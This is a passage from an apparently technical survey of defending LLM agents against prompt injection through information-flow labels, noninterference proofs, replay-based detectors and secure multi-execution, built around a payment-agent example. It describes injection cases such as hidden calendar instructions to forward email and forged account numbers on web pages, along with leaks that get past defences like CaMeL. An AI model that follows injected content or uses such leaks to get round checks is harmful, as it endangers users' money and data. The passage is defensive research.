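The loss of completed tasks is partly due to coarse rules. *SPA* requires every argument of a tool to meet the same standard, so a payment would fail if its memo quoted a web page. The researchers suggest separate requirements for each argument as future work. In Fan and colleagues' controlled tests, this change raised the share of harmless actions that went through from 58.3% to 100%. The gain on real tasks would probably be smaller, since many use untrusted data in the arguments that matter most.

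### Who writes the tags and rules

All of these systems depend on someone to set them up correctly, and language models can do part of that work. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), OpenAI's older model o1 and human annotators independently labeled 80 tools. Their agreement was 0.95 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But o1 rated a tool that opens web pages as low-sensitivity, while the humans rated it as moderate because it could lead users to phishing sites.

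PACT's automatic setup assigned the correct role to 87.1% of arguments and the correct origin to 77.4% of values on 20 real tools. The effect of mistakes depends on which roles are wrong. The system still stopped 88% of attacks when Fan and colleagues assigned half the roles wrongly at random, but only 40% when they labeled every destination as ordinary content. Roles are hard to infer from argument names because "query" may be harmless text in a search tool and a command in a database tool. A cautious default avoids some of these errors. *CaMeLoT*, for example, treats a value as untrusted if it cannot determine the origin before the run, which causes more false alarms.

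The initial work may be manageable. Fan and colleagues spent 75 minutes writing rules for 15 tools and then ran PACT for a week. It blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 harmless calls. A week is too short to show how much maintenance the rules need. The firm would have to add new suppliers to its address book, decide whose emails may set an amount, and review its rules whenever a tool changed. It would also have to protect the address book. If the agent could copy account 0098 there from a web page without keeping the original tag, every later payment to that account would pass the check.

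## View four: prove noninterference for the whole agent program

Tags protect a payment only if every operation in the agent's program preserves them. If one operation drops a tag, the later checks pass and nobody notices. Garby and colleagues argue that such gaps are likely, because an information-flow guarantee covers only what is tracked, and systems rarely track everything. They found several gaps in CaMeL, including one that made CaMeL treat untrusted values as trusted whenever a program inserted them into longer text.

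The fourth approach is to write the whole agent in a language that labels every value and updates the labels at every step, and to prove that no program in this language can violate a form of noninterference. The proof covers every agent written in the language, including agents that generate and run their own code. Because the language also labels the decision to pay, the proof covers influence that separate checks on a payment's arguments miss, such as the influence of the late-fee notice in run A.

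### The program-counter label

A program-counter label, or pc, records what has influenced the program's path to the current instruction. It starts as { }. When the program branches on a value, the pc gains that value's label until the branch ends, and everything the program computes inside the branch inherits it. Suppose the agent's program contains these lines, where late_fee is an answer that a quarantined model extracted from Larkin's page:

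```
if late_fee:
    pay(account="7731", amount=420)
```

The answer has the label {U}, so the pc inside the branch is {U}. The account number and the amount gain the warning U, so a pay tool that requires trusted arguments rejects the call, which stops run A. If the payment came after the branch, the pc would be { } again and the call would go through. Allowing it is correct, because the agent would have paid regardless of what the page contained. *SPA* uses the same idea when it labels the steps inside a branch of a plan.

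The pc protects secrets in the same way. CaMeL also tracks the pc, so it blocks a program that emails the word "rich!" inside a branch that depends on the firm's balance.

### A leak through a skipped assignment

A program can get around this check by changing a variable inside the branch and sending the email later. The program below first assumes that the firm is rich, then uses a second variable, tmp, to correct that assumption:

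```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > 3000: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email("rich!")
```

Suppose the system gives a variable a new label each time the program assigns to it, using the pc at that moment. Two runs with different balances then look like this:

| Line | Balance $3,600 | Balance $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | rich = True { }, tmp = True { } | rich = True { }, tmp = True { } |
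| 3 | Assignment runs: tmp = False {S} | Assignment skipped: tmp = True { } |
| 4 | Assignment skipped: rich = True { } | Assignment runs: rich = False { } |
| 5 | Email sent, pc = { } | No email |

The email goes out exactly when the balance exceeds 3,000 dollars, but no check fails in either run. In the first run, the balance affects rich by preventing an assignment, and the system cannot label the result of an assignment that the program skips. In the second run, the program skips the assignment to tmp, so tmp stays public and the pc is { } when the program sets rich to False.

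Garby and colleagues trace this example to work by Fenton in 1974 and Denning in 1976. They report that CaMeL has this leak because it raises a variable's label only on the branch the program takes.

### Halting the run

Austin and Flanagan (2009), in *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis*, call a variable like tmp "partially leaked". It contains private data, but its label is private in some runs and public in others. The no-sensitive-upgrade rule prevents such variables from arising. A program may assign to a variable x only if

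pc ⊑ label(x)

and it halts if it tries to do so otherwise. In the example, the run with 3,600 dollars now halts at line 3, where the pc is {S} and tmp is public. The run with 2,000 dollars finishes without sending anything, so an outsider receives no email in either case.

Austin and Flanagan showed in *Efficient purely-dynamic information flow analysis* (2009) that a check made during the run can guarantee noninterference in a language like JavaScript, with no separate analysis of the code. This is consistent with the proof that a single-trace monitor cannot detect violations without false alarms, because the check causes many of them. Bichhawat, Rajani and colleagues point out that it halts a program even if the program never uses the variable again. Austin and Flanagan also proposed a more permissive version, which marks the variable as partially leaked and lets the program continue until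 it uses the variable unsafely. Alternatively, a programmer can label tmp as secret before the branch, so that its label is the same in both runs.

### Conversations in the LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a language that extends the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language built from functions. Ordinary values in LLMbda never change after they are created, so there are no assignments to skip. A programmer would define tmp with an expression that gives False if the balance exceeds 3,000 and True otherwise. The program always evaluates one of these two alternatives inside the branch, so tmp has the label {S} in both runs.

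The conversation with the language model does change, and LLMbda has three main operations for handling it:

- @e sends the value of e to the model as a prompt and returns the response as data or code.
- fork e evaluates e in a copy of the conversation, then discards the copy and keeps the result.
- clear empties the conversation.

The conversation's label is the join of the labels on everything the program has sent, and responses inherit it. If the program runs a response as code, the conversation's label becomes the pc. An injection on a web page may still cause the model to write malicious code, but everything that code computes is labeled U.

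These operations reduce the dual-model pattern to a short function that a programmer can use wherever it is needed:

```
quarantine(prompt) = fork (clear; @prompt)
```

To find out about Larkin's late fee, the agent passes this function a question and the text of the page. The model reads the page in a temporary conversation that starts empty. The answer has the label {U}, but the main conversation keeps the label { } because it never contains the page. CaMeL and FIDES build this separation into their architecture, whereas an LLMbda program can isolate some steps and not others.

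The halting rule also applies to the conversation. In one demonstration, a program sends the model a message saying that x is false. If a secret is true, the program then sends a second message saying to set x to true. Finally, it asks for x. When the secret is true, the interpreter halts the program at the second message, because the pc is {S} and the conversation is public. Raising the conversation's label at that point would not prevent the leak, because a run with a false secret would skip the second message and leave the conversation public.

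### The theorem

Garby and colleagues prove termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, which means that protected inputs may affect whether the program finishes but may not affect its visible results in any other way. Ideally, protected inputs would not affect the probability of anything an observer sees, but the halting rule makes this impossible because a secret can determine whether a run halts.

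To state this precisely, let m be an observer's label. The observer sees only values whose labels may flow to m. Let s₀ and s₁ be two starting states, each consisting of a program with its data and a conversation. Write μ₀(q) for the probability that the program finishes with visible result q when it starts from s₀, and μ₁(q) for the same probability from s₁. These probabilities can add up to less than 1. The remainder, written div(μ), is the probability that the program does not finish, either because it halts with an error or because it runs forever. The theorem is

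s₀ ~ₘ s₁ ⇒ ∃ω: μ₀(q) ≤ ω(q) and μ₁(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q, with Σ ω(q) ≤ 1

where ~ₘ means that the two states look the same to the observer. The theorem requires a single distribution ω that is at least as large as both μ₀ and μ₁ for every result. This means that one could make the two sets of results identical just by making the program finish more often.

Setting m = {U} gives the rule about secrets, because this observer sees untrusted data but nothing secret. Setting m = {S} gives the rule about web influence on payments, because this observer sees nothing untrusted. An attacker who changes a page then cannot affect any result that lacks the warning U, except by stopping the program.

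Without the halting rule, the program with the skipped assignment produces "email" with probability 1 when the balance is 3,600 dollars and "no email" with probability 1 when it is 2,000. A suitable ω would have to give both results probability 1, for a total of 2, so none exists. With the halting rule, the program produces no result when the balance is 3,600 dollars and still produces "no email" with probability 1 when it is 2,000. An ω that gives "no email" probability 1 therefore satisfies the definition for both balances.

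The theorem also limits how different the visible results can be:

½ Σ |μ₀(q) − μ₁(q)| ≤ ½ (div(μ₀) + div(μ₁))

If the program always finishes, the two distributions must be identical. If it fails to finish 2% of the time from each starting state, they can differ by at most 0.02. In the halting-rule example, one case always halts and the other always finishes, so the limit and the actual difference are both 0.5.

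Garby and colleagues first tried a simpler definition that compared only the runs that finish, but it was wrong. Suppose a program tosses a coin. If the coin shows heads and a secret is true, the program halts before finishing. Otherwise, it reports the toss. The secret affects only whether the program finishes. But among the finished runs, tails has probability 1 when the secret is true and ½ when it is false, so under the simpler definition this would be a forbidden leak.

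The proof constructs ω with a second, imaginary way of running the program, which skips any computation that acquires a label the observer is not allowed to see and returns an empty value instead. This run never uses hidden data, so it gives the same distribution from both starting states. It also gives every visible result at least as much probability as the real program does, because a skipped computation cannot halt the run or loop forever. The probabilities sum to at most 1, so this distribution meets all the requirements for ω.

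The proof assistant Lean has checked the noninterference proof, which covers every LLMbda program. The interpreter that runs the agents is also written in Lean, and a further theorem shows that it follows the mathematical definition of the language. This rules out the kind of coding mistake that created the gaps in CaMeL. The proof does not cover the network request to the model. It assumes that each response comes from a probability distribution determined by the conversation.

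### How a retry loop multiplies a small leak

Whether a run halts can reveal one bit about a secret. Most information-flow systems allow this leak, but it becomes serious if someone can repeat it. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL allows it to be repeated. CaMeL's interpreter tracks labels inside each attempt at a task, but an ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter starts a new attempt when one fails. The loop has no labels, so it can pass the fact that the policy blocked one attempt to the next as public information. A program that tests a different threshold in each attempt could reveal any whole-dollar balance below about one million dollars in 20 attempts.

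It is unclear how easily an attacker could exploit this leak or the skipped assignment. Garby and colleagues show programs that leak, but an attacker would also have to get CaMeL to run one. CaMeL's planner writes its first program before the agent reads anything untrusted. Later attempts can depend on error messages from earlier ones. CaMeL censors these messages to limit the risk, but without a formal guarantee. A planner can also write dangerous code without any injection. In two tests with CaMeL's policy checks off, the user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the planner wrote a loop that could carry out whatever instructions were there. The attacker's instructions in the file then succeeded.

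Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues built, keeps its retry loop inside LLMbda. A loop that carried labels from one attempt to the next would soon make the whole agent untrusted, so Randori first tests its program on invented data. It can revise the program as often as necessary without learning anything about the real account. It then writes a final version and runs it once on the real data, but the program may still halt because the tests don't reveal violations of information-flow rules.

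### Endorsement in plain view

The firm may decide that a late-fee notice is a good reason to pay early. In LLMbda, a programmer expresses this decision with an explicit operation called endorse. If the program endorses the answer about the late fee before branching on it, the pc stays trusted and the payment can go through. A reviewer can search the program for every use of endorse and check whether each exception is justified, which is harder with the automatic exceptions in FIDES.

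Two restrictions limit the damage from a bad endorsement. First, endorsing a value leaves its warning S in place. Garby and colleagues prove that secrets stay protected however the program uses endorse and whatever the untrusted input is. Second, endorse has no effect inside an untrusted branch, because its result still inherits the pc. Code that the model writes after reading a malicious page therefore cannot endorse its own data. This protection fails if the program has already endorsed the page, because the code then runs as trusted. Garby and colleagues describe a stricter version that marks endorsed values and halts if the program tries to endorse one again.

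They also describe a version that endorses only values from a fixed list. A yes-or-no answer about a late fee would qualify, but an account number would not. The program has to endorse the value before checking the list, because checking the untrusted value first would make the branch untrusted and the endorsement useless. If the value is not on the list, the program continues with the original, untrusted copy. As in FIDES, this should limit an attacker to log₂ n bits for a list of n values, though they have not yet proved it.

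A visible exception can still be unsafe. Randori lets the model insert endorsements when it writes the program. In two of its 1,296 test runs under attack, the user asked for a payment described in a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. Randori endorsed the false details. The task required trusting the file, and the model wrote the endorsement before the agent read it, so the injection did not cause the endorsement. Without endorse, Randori would have blocked the attack, but it also could not have paid a genuine bill described in a file.

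### An earlier proof for one architecture

*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) proves a related guarantee for a single design, f-secure. A planner proposes one step at a time, an executor carries it out, and a monitor removes untrusted results before the planner chooses the next step. The monitor checks each item separately, so if a search returns two budgets from colleagues and a malicious email from a stranger, the planner still sees the budgets and can decide whether to notify the manager.

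Let Q₁ and Q₂ be two versions of all the information available to the system, identical in everything trusted. For every request q and every sequence of steps π, the theorem is

Pr[π | q, Q₁] = Pr[π | q, Q₂]

This resembles the two-run formula for payments, with probabilities in place of fixed outcomes. It covers the choice of steps but not the untrusted data that passes through them. A step can refer to "the output of step 1" without including that output, so two runs can have the same plan but pay different accounts.

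Wu and colleagues prove the theorem one step at a time. The planner receives the same trusted information in both versions, so it has the same probability of proposing each next step. Executing the step cannot rewrite the plan, and any output that depends on untrusted data is itself untrusted. But the proof leaves out retries. When a step fails, the monitor asks the planner for another. Untrusted data can determine whether a step fails, but as in CaMeL, the cause of the retry carries no label. Suppose the planner would choose one file reader 70% of the time and another 30%. A file that crashes the first reader would make the second appear in every completed plan. Wu and colleagues exclude attacks on availability, which may cover this case, but the equation as written does not hold for it.

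### Enforcement through a typed language

*Language-Based Agent Control* uses an existing language, Haskell, for the whole application. The developer specifies what type of program the agent may produce, the model writes the program, and the system, ELBA, checks its type before running it. A Haskell type describes both the form of a result and the effects a program may have, such as writing to a file. If the developer asks for a calculation that returns a whole number, ELBA rejects any program that would also delete files.

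In a longer example, an agent compiles a bibliography using only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that fetches an entry returns a value of type Trusted, and the agent has no other way to create such a value. The function that writes to the bibliography accepts only Trusted values. The agent can sort and filter the entries, but a program that tries to write an invented entry fails the type check. In tests, none of the 925 citations from this agent had false details, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent that could search the web.

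ELBA controls information flow with LIO, a Haskell library that checks labels while the program runs. LIO keeps one current label that covers everything the program has read so far. Reading a web page raises this label, and writing to a place that requires trusted data then causes an error. To avoid tainting the whole program, the agent can read the page in a separate computation, which returns its result in a sealed, labeled form. Unlike the quarantined model in the dual-model pattern, a second model inside that computation can call tools if its own label permits each call.

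The main theorem is that any property Haskell guarantees for all well-typed programs also holds when those programs call agents. These can be properties of sets of traces, so they can include noninterference. The proof replaces each agent call with an ordinary function that requests code from the model, checks its type and runs it. The theorem only carries over guarantees that the language or library already provides. It also treats the model as a fixed function, so it does not cover randomness, which the LLMbda theorem does.

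This makes the quality of the library important. *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* (Buiras, Stefan and Russo, 2014) showed that carelessly extending LIO to let labels change during a run would open a high-capacity covert channel, and it presented a safe design. An agent developer who writes a new label tracker instead of using LIO loses the benefit of such work and may repeat old mistakes.

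### What a whole-program proof gives up

The firm must accept that some harmless tasks will halt. A halt can also leave a task half finished, for example when the agent has made a payment but not yet recorded it. Labeling values in advance and isolating untrusted text prevent some halts, but not those where the task itself requires a forbidden flow.

The language can be an obstacle too. LLMbda is not in models' training data, so Randori's prompt must include its grammar and fourteen rules about common mistakes. LLMbda also has no built-in error recovery. Haskell is much more familiar to models, and ELBA's models failed to produce a well-typed program within the allowed retries in only 7 of 2,688 test runs. A firm with an existing agent would still have to rewrite it, because the guarantee in *Language-Based Agent Control* requires the surrounding application to be in the same language.

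The LLMbda theorem compares the conversation and the result at the end of a run, so it does not cover how long the run takes. An agent that answers more slowly when the balance is high can satisfy the theorem and still leak information about the balance. The theorem also does not cover messages that an observer receives before the run ends. A program could send an outsider the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and halt at a secret number. The last message would reveal the whole secret, even though halting counts as a small leak when the observer sees only final results. Randori's tests avoid this problem because its tools change a simulated bank account inside the program, and the test software reads the account only at the end. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that a better model would include interaction with outside tools.

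Finally, the proof takes the initial labels as given. The developer has to label every source correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool. A payment based on a forged invoice sent from the bookkeeper's own account would still be consistent with the theorem.

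## View five: compare runs

A firm that cannot rewrite its agent in a new language can still test it by running it twice, with the same trusted inputs but different web pages, and comparing the payments. Noninterference is a requirement on pairs of runs, so a pair of runs is the most direct evidence about it. The test needs no labels or access to the agent's code, and it raises no false alarm about the harmless agent that pays on arrival whatever Larkin's terms are. Most of the language models that missed the scheduling leak when they judged single actions caught it when they saw both runs.

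The difficulties are in obtaining a suitable second run and in interpreting a difference when the agent behaves randomly.

### Self-composition

Self-composition turns the search for a pair of runs into a search for a single run of a larger system. The larger system consists of two copies of the original, running side by side. For the payment agent, one looks for trusted inputs x and two web pages w and w′ such that

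payments(x, w) ≠ payments(x, w′)

Both copies receive the same x, so any difference between them must come from the page. Runs A and B are a solution, where w is the page with the late-fee notice and w′ is the page without it.

If the system is described in logical formulas, a solver can search for violations. Pandey and colleagues found the scheduling leak in their formal models this way. Their program requires the two copies to have the same task and free slots, and the solver searches for a case where the offers differ. If no solution exists, the model has no violation within the number of steps searched.

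That conclusion applies only to the formal model. Nobody can reduce a large language model to a few formulas, so we have to test a real agent by running it on different pages instead of using a solver. Such tests can find a violation but cannot rule one out, because there is always another page to try.

### Monitors that remember earlier runs

A monitor can also compare runs as they occur. The usual language for its rules is HyperLTL, which extends the temporal formulas used for single traces with variables that stand for whole traces. Adapted to payments, the formula that Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner give for observational determinism is

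∀π ∀π′ (□(trusted_π = trusted_π′) → □(pay_π = pay_π′))

Here π and π′ are any two runs, □ again means "at every point", and the subscript shows which run a value comes from. If the two runs' trusted inputs match at every point, their payments must too.

This version has a gap. Suppose that in one run the bookkeeper sends another email a week after the payment. The trusted inputs now differ, so the formula no longer requires the payments to match, although the email came too late to explain them. Finkbeiner and colleagues use a variant that closes the gap:

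∀π ∀π′ ((pay_π = pay_π′) W (trusted_π ≠ trusted_π′))

W means "until, if ever". The payments must match until the trusted inputs first differ.

A monitor for the spending limit can discard a run once it is over, but a monitor for either of these formulas cannot, because a later run may have the same trusted inputs and different payments. Finkbeiner and colleagues show that a monitor for rules of this kind has to keep the outputs for every set of inputs so far. It can save some work by storing the shared beginnings of runs once and by checking each pair in one order instead of two. The firm would still have to protect a growing archive of invoices and balances.

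Correcting violations is harder than finding them. Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2022), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties*, study monitors that change a system's outputs to keep it within a HyperLTL rule. They prove that the problem is undecidable in general when runs arrive one after another, meaning that no algorithm solves every case, but they give algorithms for simpler cases such as safety properties. In the payment example, once run A has paid today, nobody can change it. If run B then arrives with the same trusted inputs, the monitor can match them only by making run B pay early too.

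### Constructing the missing run

Ordinary logs seldom contain the pair of runs such a monitor needs. The two runs must have the same request, invoice and balance but different web pages. By the time the next invoice arrives, the amount and the balance have probably changed as well.

*Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) measured this problem in a simulation. A robot crosses a grid to a secret target, passing through a public list of areas. An observer sees only which area the robot is in. Two runs with the same list must look the same to the observer, whatever the targets. A passive monitor sometimes needed hundreds of runs to find a violation. With lists of more than nine areas, it found none in 2,048 runs, because pairs of informative runs with the same list were too rare.

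Their solution is a generator, a function that constructs more runs from one the monitor has observed. Here it sampled runs with the same public list, and the monitor then usually found the violation after observing one or two runs. For the payment agent, a generator would rerun the agent with the trusted inputs from a real run but different pages.

Generators also let a monitor check requirements of the form "for every run there exists another", which it often cannot settle from observed runs alone. Chalupa and colleagues tested one such requirement on 30 programs, with 200 observed runs of each. Without a generator, the monitor wrongly reported violations in some programs because the matching run was not among the 200. Adding a generator let the monitor search the program's possible paths and find the match.

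The verdict depends on the generator that constructs the other run. A difference in payments proves a violation only if the agent could have produced that run, and a match proves compliance only if the generator covers every run the agent could produce. Rerunning the agent meets the first condition but not the second. Asking a model to write a hypothetical run, as Xu did, meets neither.

### Replaying an agent

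Counterfactual replay applies this idea to agents. The system returns to an earlier point in a run, changes the untrusted content and queries the model again. This has several practical requirements:

- **Tools without side effects.** The replay must not send a second payment. The system can record the calls that the model proposes without executing them.
- **A restored environment.** The conversation, the inbox and the balance must be as they were. Otherwise a difference may have nothing to do with the page.
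- **A suitable replacement for the content.** A blank page may simply make the agent search again. A page that mentions no late fee before the end of the month would expose the influence in run A, but one that states the same deadline in other words would not.

Long replays are harder than short ones. If the replayed agent calls a tool that the original never used, there is no recorded result to return, so someone has to simulate one. Two recent defences against prompt injection avoid this by comparing only the next action.

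### AttriGuard: ask again with weaker wording

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, start from the idea that in a normal task the user's request supplies the reason for an action, while outside content supplies facts. In an injection, the outside content supplies the reason too. Whenever the agent proposes a tool call, their system tests it as follows:

1. A second language model rewrites the outside content to make it less commanding. It turns structured data into plain sentences and instructions into reports, so "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent."
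2. The agent's model chooses again, given the same request, the same past actions and the rewritten content. Keeping the past actions fixed stops small, harmless differences from accumulating.
3. The system looks for the original call among the new proposals. If the tool and the arguments match, the call goes ahead. If only the tool matches, another model judges whether the call still fits the user's request.
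4. If the call fails this test, the system blocks it and returns an empty result with a warning.

In the main comparison on AgentDojo, none of the standard attacks succeeded:

| | Tasks completed, no defence | AttriGuard | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.6% | 67.4% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8% | 54.4% | 37.0% |

These results come from runs without attacks, and they exclude tasks in which the user lets outside content fully determine the action. The replay adds a query to the agent's model whenever the agent proposes a tool call, plus queries for rewriting and judging. On Llama, the agent's input roughly doubled, from 22,770 to 45,419 tokens per task, and the time rose from 14 to 41 seconds.

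He and colleagues say the defence is not provably robust. They also tested it against an attacker who knew how it worked and had 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in four cases with Gemini and six with Llama, or 6.6% and 9.8%, compared with 25–82% against the other defences tested. In every successful attack, the injected text presented a website as a source of further information, and the agent visited it. Visiting the website was a plausible part of the task, so the agent proposed the visit in the replay as well.

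False alarms are a greater concern on long tasks, because every legitimate call has to pass its own replay check. Llama's completion rate on travel tasks, some of which need up to 18 calls, was about 20 percentage points lower with the defence.

### AgentSentry: four replays after a tool result

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, run their test whenever a tool returns something, before the agent acts on it. They combine two versions of the tool result with two versions of the user's message:

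| | Original tool result | Cleaned tool result |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | What will the agent do next? | Does it still propose that action? |
| Fixed audit question | Does any passage try to direct the agent, and to do what? | Does the action that the passage called for disappear? |

The two replays with the original result come first. The audit identifies any passages that try to take control, and the system deletes those passages to make the cleaned result. It then calculates two differences:

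S_L = p(a | request, original) − p(a | request, cleaned)

S_M = p(b | audit, original) − p(b | audit, cleaned)

Here a is the agent's next action, b is the action the suspicious passages called for, and p is the share of replays in which the action appears. The main alarm goes off only if both differences are positive. In the tests, the system ran each combination once, so p was always 0 or 1. Two further rules check for influence that grows over three tool results or appears later.

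In one test, a user asked the agent to arrange a lunch, and a calendar entry contained hidden instructions to forward the user's unread email. The audit found the instructions at the first two checks, but the agent's next actions were to look up a contact and create the event. The agent still proposed each action when the system removed the instructions, so the system allowed both. At the third check, the agent proposed reading the unread email. It no longer proposed this when the system removed the instructions, which triggered the alarm.

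After an alarm, the agent continues from the cleaned result. When Zhang and colleagues made the system stop at each alarm instead, the share of office tasks it completed under attack fell from 92.3% to 55.4%.

None of the 949 AgentDojo attacks succeeded on any of the three models tested, whereas average success rates without a defence were 26–39%. The system intervened in two to five of the 97 harmless tasks, depending on the model. On longer tasks designed to delay or spread out the attack, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded. The average number of model calls rose from 4.5 to 8.0 on harmless tasks and from 4.5 to 9.6 under attack. The increase is smaller than four calls per tool result because the system reuses the agent's original proposal and skips the cleaned replays when there is nothing to delete.

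Zhang and colleagues also tested AttriGuard and got less favourable results than its developers reported. On average, 1.5–7.3% of attacks succeeded, and AttriGuard intervened in 21–26% of harmless tasks. They were comparing it with their own system and used different models, so neither set of figures is enough to establish how well it works in general.

### Why these replays do not establish noninterference

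Both systems would probably allow run A. Larkin's late-fee notice is a statement of fact, so AttriGuard's rewriting would preserve it, and AgentSentry's audit would have no command to delete. In the replay, the agent would still read about the fee and propose paying today. False payment details can get through in the same way. In tests of attacks tailored to AgentSentry, the only two that survived presented a false recipient as ordinary data.

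Replacing the whole page would not be enough to find the notice's influence if the system replayed only the payment step. By step 4, the conversation contains the question "Pay $420 to account 7731 today?" and the owner's "Yes". The notice prompted that question, but the replay keeps past actions fixed, so the agent would presumably pay again without the notice. To find the influence, the system would have to replace the page at step 3 or rerun the whole task.

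A difference between replays also does not prove wrongdoing. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice without giving her account number. The agent has to look it up, so the result of the lookup must influence the payment. An attacker who replaces Alice with someone else also influences the payment. Replay may reveal both influences but does not show which one the user authorised.

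Ahad and colleagues tested AttriGuard on 240 authorised calls and 240 unauthorised ones, built from 24 matched cases. It blocked 47.1% of the authorised calls and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The judging step was stricter with unauthorised calls, but fewer of them reached it. The system lets through calls that the replay reproduces exactly, and this happened more often with unauthorised calls.

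The defence did much better when the agent ran whole tasks. With conflicting text in the tool results, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and in 2 of 70 with it. After 12 of the 13 blocked unauthorised proposals, the agent went on to do what the user wanted. But it never recovered after any of the nine times the system blocked an authorised proposal. The tested version also had a fault that let some tool calls run unchecked after a block. Replay still provides useful evidence for blocking injections, but it is a poor test of whether an action is authorised.

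### How many runs a random agent needs

A single replay can mislead when an agent behaves randomly. Suppose an agent pays on the same day in 20% of runs, whatever the page contains. If it has just proposed such a payment, one independent replay will fail to reproduce it 80% of the time. He et al. reduced this problem by using the model's least random setting but still saw occasional variation between runs.

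A reliable comparison has to estimate how often the agent pays under each condition. If the two rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of runs needed per condition is approximately

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal and an 80% chance of detecting the difference when they are not. For a payment rate of 10% with one page and 20% with another:

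n ≈ 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196

The firm therefore needs about 200 runs per condition, or 400 in total. AgentSentry's harmless tasks average 4.5 model calls per run without a defence, so 400 runs at that rate would take about 1,800 calls. A large effect takes far fewer runs to detect. If a forged deadline raised the rate of same-day payments from 20% to 90%, about ten runs per condition would be enough.

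These figures are for one pair of pages. Testing more pages requires more runs, and it also produces more false alarms unless the firm sets a stricter threshold for each test. Such testing is practical before deployment or in an occasional audit, but hardly before every payment.

### Secure multi-execution

Running two copies can also prevent the influence, so there is no need to detect it. Devriese and Piessens proposed this method, secure multi-execution, in *Noninterference through Secure Multi-Execution* (2010). The system runs one copy of the program for each security level and replaces any input a copy isn't allowed to use with a default value. In the version for secrets that Chalupa and colleagues describe, one copy receives the secrets, the other receives defaults, and the public outputs come from the copy without the secrets.

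The payment rule needs one copy that may use web content and one that may not:

| | Payment copy | Open copy |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's request and bookkeeper's email | Receives them | Receives them |
| Web pages | Receives a fixed placeholder | Receives them |
| Calls that the system executes | Payments and questions about them | Web searches and reports on their results |

In the Larkin example, the open copy reads the late-fee notice and proposes paying today, but the system discards that proposal. The payment copy sees only the placeholder and leaves the invoice until the end of the month. With the harmless agent that pays on arrival regardless, the payment copy also pays on arrival, so there is no false alarm. A forged account number on the page cannot reach the payment copy.

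The guarantee does not depend on sample sizes. The page never enters the payment copy, so changing the page cannot change the probability of any payment. This holds only if the copies are properly separate. They must not share a memory that the open copy can write to, and questions about payments must come from the payment copy. If the open copy could ask them, the page could prompt a question and influence payments through the owner's answer.

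Pandey and colleagues point out that this kind of prevention requires an extra execution and loses whatever the excluded information would have contributed. If Larkin's late fee is genuine, the firm will pay it, because the copy that read the notice cannot move the payment to an earlier date. A task such as paying a bill published on a web page becomes impossible. If the balance were protected as well, the payment copy would have to work with a default balance, because Larkin sees the payment. That copy might then pay an invoice that the firm cannot afford.

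A variant that Chalupa and colleagues attribute to Rafnsson and Sabelfeld compares the two copies' outputs and treats a difference as a sign of a leak. When the outputs differ, the firm could ask the owner a better question than the one in the original trace. The system could explain that the agent would pay today only when it can read Larkin's page, and show the notice. If the owner then agreed, they would be approving the page's influence on the payment as well as the amount and the account.

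## View six: require something weaker than noninterference

An owner who sees the late-fee notice and agrees to pay early has decided that its influence is legitimate. Many useful tasks depend on influences and disclosures that somebody wants. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes a calendar assistant that answers emailed meeting requests from anyone with the user's availability. An outsider's email changes what the assistant does, and the reply reveals part of the calendar, so the assistant violates noninterference for both integrity and confidentiality when it works as intended. A payment agent that checks the balance before paying has the same problem.

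If every agent that works as intended violates a requirement, a violation doesn't show that anything went wrong. The sixth view therefore replaces noninterference with a requirement that permits intended flows and forbids all others, but defining which flows are intended is difficult.

### A stated release policy

One answer is to list what the program may declassify. *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, by Sabelfeld and Myers, calls each permitted release an escape hatch, meaning an expression whose value outsiders may learn although the data behind it stays secret. The average of a list of salaries is an example. The function D in the scheduling example has the same role.

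Let M₁ and M₂ be two starting states of the program's memory, and let e₁ to eₙ be the escape hatches. Writing =_L for "has the same public data", the program satisfies delimited release if, for all M₁ and M₂,

M₁ =_L M₂ and eᵢ(M₁) = eᵢ(M₂) for every i ⇒ an outsider sees the same results from M₁ and M₂

Sabelfeld and Myers illustrate the definition with an electronic wallet. The balance is secret, while the price of an item and the total spent so far are public. The program declassifies whether the balance covers the price. If it does, the program subtracts the price from the balance and adds it to the total. Suppose the price is 420 dollars. Balances of 3,600 and 2,000 dollars both cover it, and the total rises by 420 in both cases, so the program satisfies the definition. It fails noninterference because a balance of 300 dollars leaves the total unchanged.

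An attacker can abuse the same escape hatch by repeating the purchase in a loop. The loop halves the price from 2,048 dollars down to 1 and buys whenever the remaining balance is sufficient. A balance of 3,600 dollars pays for the items at 2,048, 1,024, 512 and 16, so the public total ends at 3,600. Delimited release rejects this program because balances of 3,600 and 2,000 dollars both cover the initial price of 420, so the policy does not allow an outsider to distinguish them, but the program produces public totals of 3,600 and 2,000.

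The definition controls what the program releases but not who decides what to release. *Declassification*, by Sabelfeld and Sands, describes a policy that lets a system reveal up to four digits of a credit card number at each purchase. An attacker who can choose which digits the system reveals could collect all sixteen in four purchases.

### Keeping attackers out of the decision

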